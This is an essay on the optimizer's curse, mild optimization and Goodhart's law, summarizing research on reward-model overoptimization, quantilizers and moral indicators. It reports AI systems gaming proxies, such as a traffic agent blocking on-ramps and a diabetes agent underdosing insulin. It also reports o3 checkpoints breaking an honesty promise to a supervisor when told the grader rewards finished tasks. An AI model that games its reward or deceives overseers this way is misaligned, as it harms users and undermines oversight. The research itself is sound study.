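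Choosing the charity with the highest corrected estimate doesn't bring back the optimizer's curse, provided the donor has the right values for m, S and N. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a forum post that explains the method, objected that it should, because the corrected figures are only another set of estimates. But when those values are right, charities that score 30 save 20 lives on average, and picking one of them because it scored 30 doesn't change that average.

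When all the scores are equally reliable, the correction lowers the high ones but doesn't change their order, so the donor still gives to the same charity and expects less from it. The choice can change when some scores are noisier than others. Another reader illustrated this with boxes of gold coins. One box is reliably labelled 50. Nine others have labels between 36 and 60, but someone has altered each of these by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The box labelled 50 is the best choice, even though another is labelled 60. The nine altered labels vary hardly more than the dice alone would cause, so those boxes probably contain similar numbers of coins, near the average label of 49. In fact, all nine contained 45.

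Statisticians call this kind of reasoning hierarchical, because the chooser uses the whole group of options to learn what a typical one is like. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used it, as did the blogger in a similar paper published a year after theirs.

### An agent that studies what people want

In 2023 the AI safety writer Roger Dearnaley extended this argument to advanced AI in *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)*. Such a value learner can do scientific research, and it tries to learn what people want while acting on its best current understanding. Dearnaley claims that these systems will need less added mildness as they become better scientists. The claim doesn't cover equally capable systems with a fixed, hand-written goal, which Dearnaley expects to cause disaster.

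A scientist has to weigh rival hypotheses and remember that, with enough comparisons, something will look impressive by chance. They also have to notice when a model no longer applies, since a theory that works for atoms may be useless for predicting how a forest behaves. A value learner's account of human preferences is also a model. If the learner can't tell when that model has stopped working, it probably can't tell with its other models either, which makes it a poor scientist and limits how dangerous it can be. If it can tell, it will mostly keep to actions where it can predict what will happen and that people will like the results.

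Dearnaley adds that the agent should be pessimistic about everything else. People arrange cities with care, so most random changes to them do harm, and an agent acting on a mistaken theory makes partly random changes. (A minefield is an exception, because grenades thrown into it at random would clear some of the mines.) To widen its choices safely, the agent must learn more about what people want. Dearnaley suggests that progress might come to depend less on new inventions than on surveys asking people what they would like done with them.

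An agent of this kind would often act like a mild optimizer, because it would avoid strange options however well they scored. But its restraint would come from its estimate of its own ignorance and would relax as it learned, whereas a quantilizer's q stays where the designer set it. Learning also avoids one difficulty with writing down a safe objective. Marklund and colleagues estimate that doing so requires an enormous amount of information, but they assume that the designer fixes the objective in advance.

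Dearnaley concedes that an agent will still suffer from the optimizer's curse if it optimizes strongly while there is much it doesn't know, including the extent of its own ignorance. In 2023, Dearnaley also did not know how to build the necessary caution into a system by training neural networks alone. An early system might also be good at physics and bad at social science, though Dearnaley expects a value learner to see this as an urgent problem and work on it.

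The step from science to values is harder than this suggests. A physicist with a wrong theory will eventually get a reading that contradicts it, but a ministry that is wrong about what care-home residents want may never find out if the residents who suffer from its policies are the least able to complain. Better statistics can't make up for those missing observations. It is also unclear whether developers can build a value learner at all. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that they can't reliably specify the training pressures that would keep a highly capable system from pursuing the wrong goals and resisting correction. A system might understand that its score is a poor guide to what people want and still pursue the score because its training rewarded doing so.

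### When the agent misjudges its own errors

The Bayesian correction works only if the agent is right about how its errors behave. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), an introduction to Smith and Winkler's work, points out that if the agent's prior beliefs differ from the true distribution, its corrected estimates may not be right on average.

This is a practical problem even for people with excellent data, and a ministry trying to estimate hidden abuse has much less evidence. Internet companies run large numbers of randomized experiments and often use the same results to pick the winning version of a product and to estimate how much better it is, which exaggerates the benefit. Mudd and colleagues (2025) designed a correction that adjusts each experiment separately, partly because the usual Bayesian methods depend on the choice of prior.

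Among the ministry's 1,000 policies, suppressing reports scores 101 but is truly worth −500, while the best honest policy scores 100 and is worth 100. If the ministry believes that signal and noise have equal variance, it will move each score halfway toward the average of about 50, which corrects 101 to 75.5 and 100 to 75. Suppression still comes first. The correction lowers the ministry's estimate of its top-scoring policy without making it any less likely to choose a disaster, because it treats the error in suppression's score as ordinary random noise.

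A better theory of the error would solve the problem completely. If the ministry thinks there is a probability p that the top policy works by hiding abuse, that policy's expected value is 101 − 601p. This falls below 100 once p exceeds 1/601, so even a slight suspicion is enough to make the ministry choose the honest policy, as long as it doesn't suspect that policy equally. The ministry then gets 100, whereas a quantilizer with q = 0.1 gets 89 on average and still chooses suppression one time in a hundred.

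But somebody has to think of the suspicion first and attach it to the right policy, whereas quantilizing requires neither step. Maximizing with a better model is therefore the stronger method against faults that people can imagine, and quantilizing gives some protection against the rest, as long as those faults are rare in ordinary behaviour.

### How much of the best future is at stake

The 11 points between 89 and 100 are the value forgone, which is the target value that mild optimization gives up compared with the best attainable choice. The loss is small in this example, and most people would gladly accept it to avoid a disaster. The maximizer's other main argument is that the loss is much larger on many moral views.

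Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks how much of the best possible future humanity would achieve if it survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring that future about. They give extinction a value of 0 and an exceptionally good future, at about the 99.99th percentile of what could happen, a value of 1. A future has a value of 0.5 if it is as good as a 50-50 gamble between extinction and that exceptionally good future. They call anything above 0.5 "mostly great" and above 0.9 a "eutopia".

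One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's test cases is a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion happy people live in freedom and peace on a restored Earth and beyond, with hardly any animal suffering. They argue that this society, though it sounds close to the best one could hope for, could still lose most of its potential value through a single error that its inhabitants might never notice. It might treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights, or hold a mistaken theory of what makes a life go well. It might also be too small.

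They suggest that value may behave like a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so that a very low score on one makes the overall value very low. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Similarly, severe chronic pain can make someone's life go badly even if they have good friends, enough money and satisfying work.

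No factor has to be that low. If five factors are each at 80% of their best, the product is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33,

so two-thirds of the value is missing. Raising all five to 90% brings the total to 59%. To reach eutopia, each has to be at about 98%. A threshold of 80% looks generous when a society applies it to one thing at a time, but it is a poor standard for the whole.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider a case where five factors take independent random values between 0 and 1. Their product then averages about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores 0.034, about 7% of the 0.48 for the best one in a thousand.

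An "easygoing" moral view counts a wide range of futures as nearly the best, while a "fussy" one counts only a narrow range. Views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy about scale. Humanity could in principle reach some 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Such views are probably also fussy about how people use the resources, since the best experiences seem to be many times better than good ones.

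Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views with an upper limit on value are also fussy, even though such views seem easier to satisfy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, humanity's contribution is so small a part that its value still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends largely on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose it caps each separately, and a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the cap on good. By symmetry, one star system's worth of bad gets at least halfway to the cap on bad. A civilization spread over 10²² stars then falls short of mostly great if even one part in 10²² of it is bad.

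A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit is easygoing, but it has an odd consequence. If a future contained a million galaxies of suffering exactly balanced by galaxies of happiness, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would change it from no better than extinction to mostly great.

If they are right, ordinary conduct is unlikely to lead to the best futures. They define a very fussy view as one on which a mostly great future has less than a 1% chance if people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best. Taylor's bound on quantilizers applies to good outcomes as much as to bad ones. If ordinary behaviour leads to a mostly great future less than 1% of the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses among whole courses of action will lead to one less than 10% of the time.

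### The same arithmetic with a faulty measure

When value is the product of several factors, a bad measure does as much damage as a lack of ambition. Suppose society can divide 4 units of effort among five factors, each of which can take at most 1. The best division gives each factor 0.8, for a true value of 0.33. Suppose also that the official measure multiplies only four of the factors, because nobody knows how to measure the fifth. A planner who pursues that measure shifts effort away from the fifth factor.

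| Each of the four counted factors | Omitted factor | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The measure reaches a perfect score when everything of value is gone. The early steps do little damage, but each later step does more than the one before, which is a reason to stop early if one uses this measure at all.

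The example also supports repairing the measure. If the planner includes the fifth factor at half its proper weight, by multiplying by its square root, the plan that maximizes the measure sets the other four factors at 0.89 and the fifth at 0.44. Its true value is 0.28, or 85% of the best possible. Even a rough allowance for the missing factor therefore preserves most of the value that omitting it would destroy. On a view like this, finding out what the measure omits matters far more than getting the weights exactly right.

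A factor can also be negative. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord described a person's character as a multiplier on their impact, usually between −1 and +1. Someone with a negative multiplier who scales up their impact a thousandfold does a thousand times as much harm. Ord gave Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an apparent example.

### Ninety-nine lives out of a hundred

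In his speech to effective altruists, Ord also illustrated the value lost by stopping short with a choice between saving 1 life, 99 lives or 100 lives. If only the best act is right, saving 99 is wrong, just as saving 1 is. Ord thinks the important difference is between saving 1 life and saving either 99 or 100.

Ord prefers a scalar view of rightness, on which acts are better or worse but no line separates right from wrong. Ord finds this view in some of the earliest versions of utilitarianism, including John Stuart Mill's, and thinks utilitarians are returning to it. It avoids Bradley's objection to satisficing, because cancelling children's vaccinations for no reason is worse than letting them go ahead, whatever number counts as enough.

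A scalar view removes the pressure to get the last 1%, but a reason to refuse that last 1% still has to come from doubt about the measure or from respect for other people's values. Ord's view doesn't excuse modest ambitions either. Ord told the same audience that doubling the good one has done matters as much as everything one has achieved so far.

The case also assumes that stopping short gives up only about 1% of the value. In the product of five factors, an agent that stops at 80% on each gives up 67 of every 100 lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill could accept everything Ord says about choosing between 99 and 100, but reply that humanity is choosing between 1 and 100.

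### Can people just maximize correctly?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued against maximizing in a September 2022 essay, *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* ("EA" is effective altruism). Maximizing something means putting everything else aside for it, which Karnofsky calls a terrible idea unless you are really sure you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists want to maximize the good, but they can't define it or reliably measure it, and they deeply disagree about it. For example, some think a future with more people in it is better, while others think almost the opposite, and the two groups would be enemies if both maximized without reservation.

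Maximizers can reply that lying, breaking promises and neglecting friends usually turn out badly, so anyone who maximizes correctly will avoid them. Karnofsky mostly agrees, but doubts that any argument for this is strong enough to persuade everyone. If 80% of a movement concluded that the greatest good required honesty and 20% concluded that it didn't, the movement would be unusually dishonest, and the honest members might then find honesty less useful. Spreading a goal can therefore make it harder to achieve, even if a perfect maximizer would pursue it well. Karnofsky also thinks honesty is good in itself, and would be uneasy with an argument against it even if the reasoning seemed sound.

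Karnofsky thought effective altruists mostly avoided these dangers because they were reasonable people with mixed values, who took useful jobs, gave to charity and otherwise lived much like anyone else. FTX collapsed two months later, and Karnofsky said he would make this part of the essay less reassuring if he wrote it again.

One reader objected that people are more likely to do too little than too much, because the strongest pressures on them are the wish to be liked, the wish for an ordinary family life, and the fear of looking strange or of being wrong alone. The same movement could have both problems. Most members may need encouragement to do more, while the greatest harm comes from the few who need restraint, so advice addressed to everyone will be wrong for one group or the other.

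Karnofsky's argument is strongest for human communities, where people can't check each other's calculations and rely on trust. It applies less to an agent that knows its own error rates, though the care-home example suggests such an agent would be rare.

### Lives that add less and less

Maximizing can also seem to go wrong when the measure is total wellbeing, which many utilitarians want to maximize. If future technology can create and copy digital minds, anyone who wants the greatest total should find the mind that produces the most wellbeing per unit of resources and fill the universe with copies of it. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* remarks that most people would overwhelmingly prefer a varied world to one full of copies, but that many consequentialists would have to call the world of copies at least as good.

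Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes a theory on which the copies are worse, because each experience adds less value if many similar ones already exist. MacAskill compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel under an array of small lamps. Every good experience sends current to the lamps over its own point and nearby points, but extra current makes a bright area only slightly brighter. The value of the world is the total brightness of the wheel, minus a similar total for bad experiences.

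In a toy version, the wheel has nine cells, and a cell that receives an amount x of wellbeing has brightness x/(x + 1). Brightness is 0.5 at one unit, 0.75 at three and 0.99 at 99, but never reaches 1. Copies of a single life light up at most six cells, its own and five neighbours, so any number of copies is worth less than 6, while a varied population can approach 9.

Because the theory puts a ceiling on value, it also avoids a problem for anyone who maximizes total wellbeing. Such a person should give up a very good guaranteed outcome for a 99.9% chance of one with ten times as much wellbeing and a 0.1% chance of nothing, because the gamble has the higher expected total. The same reasoning holds for each new trade, but after 50,000 trades the chance of getting anything at all is about 2 in 10²². MacAskill thinks the person should stop when more wellbeing would only mean more of what already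 exists in abundance.

Under MacAskill's full theory, a civilization with room for new kinds of good experience could go on expanding for a very long time before extra wellbeing added much less value. The theory assumes that value grows almost in proportion to wellbeing until there are very many near-copies of an experience, and that each experience covers only a tiny part of an enormous range. Once the civilization neared the limit, stopping short would seem to give up little value for the resources it saved. In the toy version, going from 90% to 99% of the maximum value for one kind of experience requires eleven times as much wellbeing.

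Saturationism also repairs the measure, and an agent could still maximize the repaired version single-mindedly. The agent would need to know which experiences count as similar, and MacAskill says we can choose this similarity structure partly because it gives attractive moral results. Anyone who turned it into an indicator could get it wrong in many ways. MacAskill also finds some of saturationism's implications for very bad worlds hard to accept.

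### What stopping short costs

In a simple model for comparing the views, a society has 495 units of resources, each of which buys one unit of any of five goods. It could buy 99 units of each. On the linear view, total value is the sum of the five amounts. On the saturating view, each amount x contributes x/(x + 1) to the total. On the multiplicative view, total value is the product of the five amounts. The last column shows the loss when the society uses all its resources but maximizes a measure that leaves out one good.

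| View | Value forgone by stopping at 80% of each good | Value forgone by stopping at 99% | Value lost by maximizing without one good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20% | 1% | 0% |
| Saturating | 0.2% | 0.01% | 20% |
| Multiplicative | 67% | 5% | 100% |

On the saturating view, mildness gives up very little value, provided that society is already near the flat part of the curve. On the linear view, the loss is proportional to the shortfall, so a society that stops at 99% loses little, while one that stays in a single galaxy loses nearly everything. On the multiplicative view, even a modest shortfall loses a lot of value, unless it is confined to the last few per cent.

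The zero in the linear row depends on all five goods being equally valuable. If the omitted good were worth a hundred times as much per unit as the others, leaving it out would lose 99% of the best attainable value. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect such differences, so someone who holds a linear view also has to worry about maximizing the wrong thing.

Suppose that stopping at 80% completely avoids the harm from an omission, an assumption that favours mild optimization. On the saturating view, a society should then stop short if the chance that its measure leaves out one of the goods is more than about 1%. On the multiplicative view, that chance would have to exceed 67%, though 5% would be enough if stopping at 99% gave the same protection. The multiplicative view therefore favours slight restraint and very good measures, and it makes heavy restraint hard to justify unless the measure probably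 leaves out a good.

People who are unsure which view is right can't simply average the answers. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who divides their belief equally among three utilitarian views, one with no upper limit on value and two with a limit. If extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 1, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on each of the other two. The average is 0.53, which makes the utopia as good as a 53% chance of the best future and a 47% chance of extinction. But averaging this way requires the gap between extinction and the best future to matter equally on all three views, which they think is implausible. In the 1920s, astronomers began to learn that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had believed. By this method, anyone who heard the news should have given the unlimited view less than a billionth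 of its former weight, just because more was at stake on it.

Other ways of comparing the views can reverse the decision. In one example, the first option gives a 90% chance of a common-sense utopia, with a 5% chance each of eutopia and extinction. The second gives a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The simple average strongly favours the first option. A method that gives each view an equal spread of values across the options favours it only slightly. A third method, which matches the views in pairs on the outcomes they seem to agree about, strongly favours the second option.

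## Whether the point of harm can be found in advance

Stopping at 80% or 99% of each good prevents harm only if the harm would have begun after that point. The same is true of a quantilizer's q and of an optimization budget, so whoever sets any of these limits needs at least a rough idea of where harm begins. Some machine-learning researchers think they can work this out from the quality of the indicator, or by measuring a sample. Others think nobody can, because nobody can write down the target.

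### A stand-in for the truth

To measure a turning point, researchers need true scores as well as proxy scores. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores for a language model's answers as the true scores. Smaller reward models, the proxies, were trained on up to 90,000 comparisons in which the gold model had marked the better of two answers. Gao and colleagues then selected more and more strongly for a high proxy score and measured how the gold score changed.

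It rose and then fell, along a curve that depended on the method. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in gold score was roughly

R = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling, and
R = d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy. Take best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.25.

| KL divergence (nats) | Samples | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
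| 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 148 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at 4 nats and falls to zero by 16. The peak is broad enough that anything from about 25 samples to 1,400 achieves at least 93% of the best gain, so a designer with a curve like this one needs only a rough estimate. Reinforcement learning needs a more accurate one. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, its gain peaks at 7.4 nats, but a designer who underestimates b by a fifth will aim for 20 nats and lose 18% of the best gain.

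Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is evidence that people can forecast over-optimization, although fitting the curve required gold scores.

Larger reward models and more data raised the peak and made the decline after it gentler. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many different comparisons did. The size of the model being optimized made surprisingly little difference, since a model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or harm, so a KL limit that suits one method may be badly wrong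 for the other.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth.

### A budget from the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, make the best recent case that designers can set a budget beforehand. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The designer learns about them from M comparisons, and a share p of all answers suits any given request. However the designer uses the comparisons, the gain can't exceed

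σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget. Once K passes ln(1 + 2pM), more pressure can't raise this limit and may do harm. The right budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, which is very slow. Five hundred times as many comparisons justify only about 6 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach rose with the data much as predicted, and the formula accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation. But they located each peak by looking at the gold scores, so they confirmed how high the peaks are but did not show that a designer without gold scores could have found them. The rule also needs a value for p, which they describe as a stylized quantity. In their model, a designer who made ideal use of the data would see the true score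 level off and never fall, so the formula marks where the gains must end, which may not be where harm begins.

### Walls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) used artificial worlds small enough for exact calculation, such as grids with a cliff along one edge, branching trees and random networks of states. In each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it with a second random reward to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true one. They then gradually raised the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random, a ministry can't use that figure to estimate how likely its own indicator is to fail, but the result does mean that a flawed proxy need not have a turning point.

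The explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction through this solid, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

Optimizing an indicator is like walking east across a floor when the target improves fastest in a direction 60° north of east. Each metre east raises the indicator by one unit and the target by half a unit, so at first the indicator is a decent guide. Then the walker meets a wall that runs south-east. Sliding along it still raises the indicator by 0.71 units per metre, but lowers the target by 0.26. If the target had improved fastest only 30° north of east, it would have kept rising along the wall. Each further wall turns the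 walker further from the original direction, so harm becomes more likely as optimization pressure grows.

A walker who knows only that the indicator and the target differ by at most some angle θ can therefore use the rule of stopping as soon as the indicator gains less than sin θ per metre. The limit is 0.87 for 60°, so the walker stops at the wall, but only 0.5 for 30°, so the walker carries on. Karwowski and colleagues proved that the rule prevents any fall in the target, and in their experiments it always did.

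Stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the kind and size of the world. This is because the rule stops the walker if any target within the angle would be harmed, even when the actual target would benefit. Had the target pointed 60° *south* of east, sliding along the wall would have raised it by 0.97 per metre, but the walker would still have stopped. Assuming too small an angle is worse. Someone who assumes 30° when the truth is 60° slides along the wall, and in the worst case does as much damage as someone with no rule.

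The experimenters knew θ because they had chosen both rewards. They suggest that a designer could estimate it from expert judgements or from the amount of data behind the proxy. The rule bases the stopping point on knowledge of how good the indicator is, so a ministry without that knowledge can't use it.

### Rare, enormous errors

An average measure of quality, such as an angle, can hide a few huge errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A tail is heavy if errors become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve.

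*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that a KL limit does not protect against heavy-tailed errors, because making a huge error slightly more common adds almost nothing to the KL divergence. Suppose that in ordinary behaviour, errors larger than t have probability 1/t² if the tail is heavy and e⁻ᵗ if it is light. In each row below, the agent makes errors larger than t common enough to add at least 10 points to its average score.

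| Error size t | New probability of a larger error | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When errors have a heavy tail, the agent can gain the same 10 points with ever smaller changes to its behavior by betting on rarer and larger errors. If the errors are unrelated to the target, none of that gain is real. A strict satisficer, which picks at random among options above a threshold, has the same problem. If the errors have a much heavier tail than the true values, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of its picks back to that of a random pick from all the options.

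If the error is light-tailed and independent of the target, and the target has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises true value without limit. Further optimization then never becomes harmful, and stopping early only reduces the true value achieved.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* includes tests of two open reward models, whose scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for text with extreme scores also found little. Using the highest-scoring text it found 1% of the time would have taken 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring about the tails but not about the independence assumption, which probably fails in real systems. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops that assumption for particular families of distributions. In those families, a heavy-tailed error produces the strong, harmful form of Goodhart's law. With a light-tailed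 error, the target still improves, but the indicator becomes an increasingly poor guide to it.

Outside those families, dependence can do harm even without a heavy tail, and moral indicators are vulnerable to this harm. Recorded abuse can't fall below zero, so a ministry's score has a ceiling and can't have a heavy upper tail. But suppressing reports both improves the score and harms residents. A ministry could examine the distribution of its scores for years without seeing anything odd.

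### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

People usually adopt an indicator because it tracks what they care about in familiar conditions. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) accordingly defines a proxy as a measure that has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward under some base policy. For example, average traffic speed is a good proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. But an AI system that maximized average speed in a traffic simulator blocked the on-ramps with parked cars, so the motorway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited indefinitely.

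Their main theorem limits how badly such a proxy can mislead:

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the agent has moved from that policy. Each action has a ratio, its probability under the agent's policy divided by its probability under the base policy, and χ² is the average of these ratios over the agent's behaviour, minus 1. For a quantilizer that selects the top fraction q, χ² is 1/q − 1.

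The ministry with 1,000 policies can use this guarantee to choose q in advance, because it needs only the correlation between recorded and true gains, which is 0.83 across its policies. The guarantee is strongest at a q of about 0.35, where it guarantees a true value of at least 64. The ministry would actually get about 81, compared with 49 for a random pick and 89 for q = 0.1, so the choice is sensible but cautious.

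Unfortunately, an audit that missed the suppression policy would find a perfect correlation, and the formula would then call for no restraint at all.

Chi-squared divergence is also a more sensible measure than KL divergence when disasters are rare. An agent that raises the probability of a disaster from one in a million to 1% seems far milder than a quantilizer with q = 0.1 when measured by KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is about 100, compared with 9 for the quantilizer.

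Laidlaw and colleagues changed both what they measured and how they measured it. Developers usually compare the agent's choices with the base policy's in each situation, but small differences in those choices can add up to serious harm. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, an agent that saved money by giving only slightly less insulin each time drove its patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range. The new method also compares how often the agent and the base policy end up in each situation. The table gives the true reward in five environments, where higher is better.

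| Environment | Base policy | Proxy with no limit | KL penalty on choices | Chi-squared penalty on situations and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Diabetes treatment (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

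Unlimited optimization was worse than the base policy every time. The new penalty always beat the usual one, though only barely for the language model, where comparing situations adds nothing. But this comparison uses each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers identified by the true reward. A designer who couldn't see the true reward would have had to rely on the theorem or guess.

### Measuring a sample of the truth

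If designers can get some true scores, they can look for the peak directly. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm for choosing how many answers to sample, or how strongly to favour the high scorers among them. It uses a batch of answers with both proxy and true scores to calculate where the true score stops rising. The designer collects true scores once, perhaps from a slower and better judge, and relies on the proxy afterwards. In one test, the proxy was perfect except among the top 5% of answers, where better answers scored lower. With about 50 samples or more, favouring high scorers by the right amount earned roughly 10% more true reward than always taking the highest scorer.

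Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that the true score has at most one turning point as the number of samples grows. This would make the search easy, because any fall would mean the peak had passed. But it can't hold for every target. Suppose options between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy are worth 1, as are the top 1%, and all others are worth 0. A random pick is then worth 0.11 on average, the best of two 0.13, the best of five 0.10 and the best of a hundred 0.63. A planner who stopped at the first fall would miss most of the value. The claim does hold when true value rises and then falls as the proxy score increases, the pattern people usually fear.

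*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, September 2026) reports a test in which a computer could check every answer. The task was to reconstruct a hidden program made of four simple operations, such as doubling or squaring. A candidate's true score was the share of eight test inputs for which it gave the right output. A learned verifier judged candidates by the operations they contained, without running them. As the verifier chose from more candidates, the true score of its choice rose from 0.079 to a peak near 512 candidates, then dropped to 0.104 by 2,048, little better than a random pick. Choosing by running the programs reached 0.831.

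When they repeated the test with a much larger space of about ten billion programs, the true score levelled off instead of collapsing. Their theory had not predicted the earlier collapse, because it assumes that proxy and true scores follow a joint normal distribution, in which case gains slow but never reverse.

Reddy and Karmakar also trained a language model by reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model. The proxy score climbed while the true score fell by 90%. When they kept correcting the reward model with a 10% stream of real results, the language model ended with six times the true score. An alarm they had specified in advance to detect when the reward model drifted from reality failed its first test. Continual checking therefore did more good than trying to recognize the danger point.

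### A turning point that moves

A measurement made early in training may not stay valid, because training can change what a system is trying to do. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. The aim was to find out whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or whatever it believed its grader, the automatic process that scores its work, would reward. A model that serves people and one that serves the grader behave identically as long as people want the same thing the model believes the grader will reward.

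To tell them apart, the researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents in which the grader rewarded the opposite of what the developers wanted. One test made the model choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they said that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's choices depended much more on what the documents said the grader rewarded.

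Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding tests, although its strength varied from test to test, and they don't claim that it holds for other tasks. Where it does hold, a designer who located the turning point using the early version would be wrong about where it lies in the late version, and couldn't detect the error from ordinary scores.

### The case that nobody can locate it

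*Take Goodhart Seriously* concludes that the turning point can't be located in advance. Whether more optimization pressure helps or harms depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the error is the gap between indicator and target. The target is what people really want, which has exceptions and depends on context. Nobody can express it mathematically, so nobody can know the tail. Training adds a second gap because, with limited data and computing power, no system ends up pursuing exactly the objective its designers wrote down. The paper therefore calls for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI, set low enough to leave a safety margin.

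The paper moves too quickly from having no formula to having no knowledge. A visitor who couldn't define good care may still recognize it in a particular home, and HedgeTune requires only judgments of that kind. The paper also treats the harmful case as the plausible default, but most of Karwowski's proxies had no turning point, and the reward models in *Catastrophic Goodhart* looked light-tailed. Those systems were far simpler than the ones the paper warns about, so this evidence weakens the claim but doesn't refute it.

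For rare errors, however, the argument is right. If inspectors check m policies at random and find no disasters, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in every m policies are disastrous. Someone who takes the best of n policies has at most n times that chance, or about 3n/m, of picking a disastrous one. To keep the risk below 1%, the inspectors must check 300 policies for every one that goes into the selection. That is feasible for the best of 10 but not for the best of 100,000. People can therefore find a turning point in advance if it comes from common errors, but not if it comes from rare errors that appear only once the search is strong enough to reach them.

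The proposed remedy has the same problem, because a regulator who knows nothing about the turning point can't tell whether a given limit leaves a safety margin. Marklund and colleagues are in a similar position, since Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that some suitable level of pressure exists.

### Moral indicators have no gold score

All of these experimenters could compare their results with a true score, either because they had invented it or because they treated a better model as the truth. Even the better models were only stand-ins. Laidlaw and colleagues decided against training a language model directly on their "true" reward because they found that enough optimization pressure could exploit it too.

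For cruelty or wellbeing, the nearest equivalent is a slower and better measure, such as long private interviews with care-home residents. A ministry could use interviews to find the point where its records stop being a good guide. But interviews have blind spots too, and will share some with the records, since residents with severe dementia can neither file a complaint nor answer questions.

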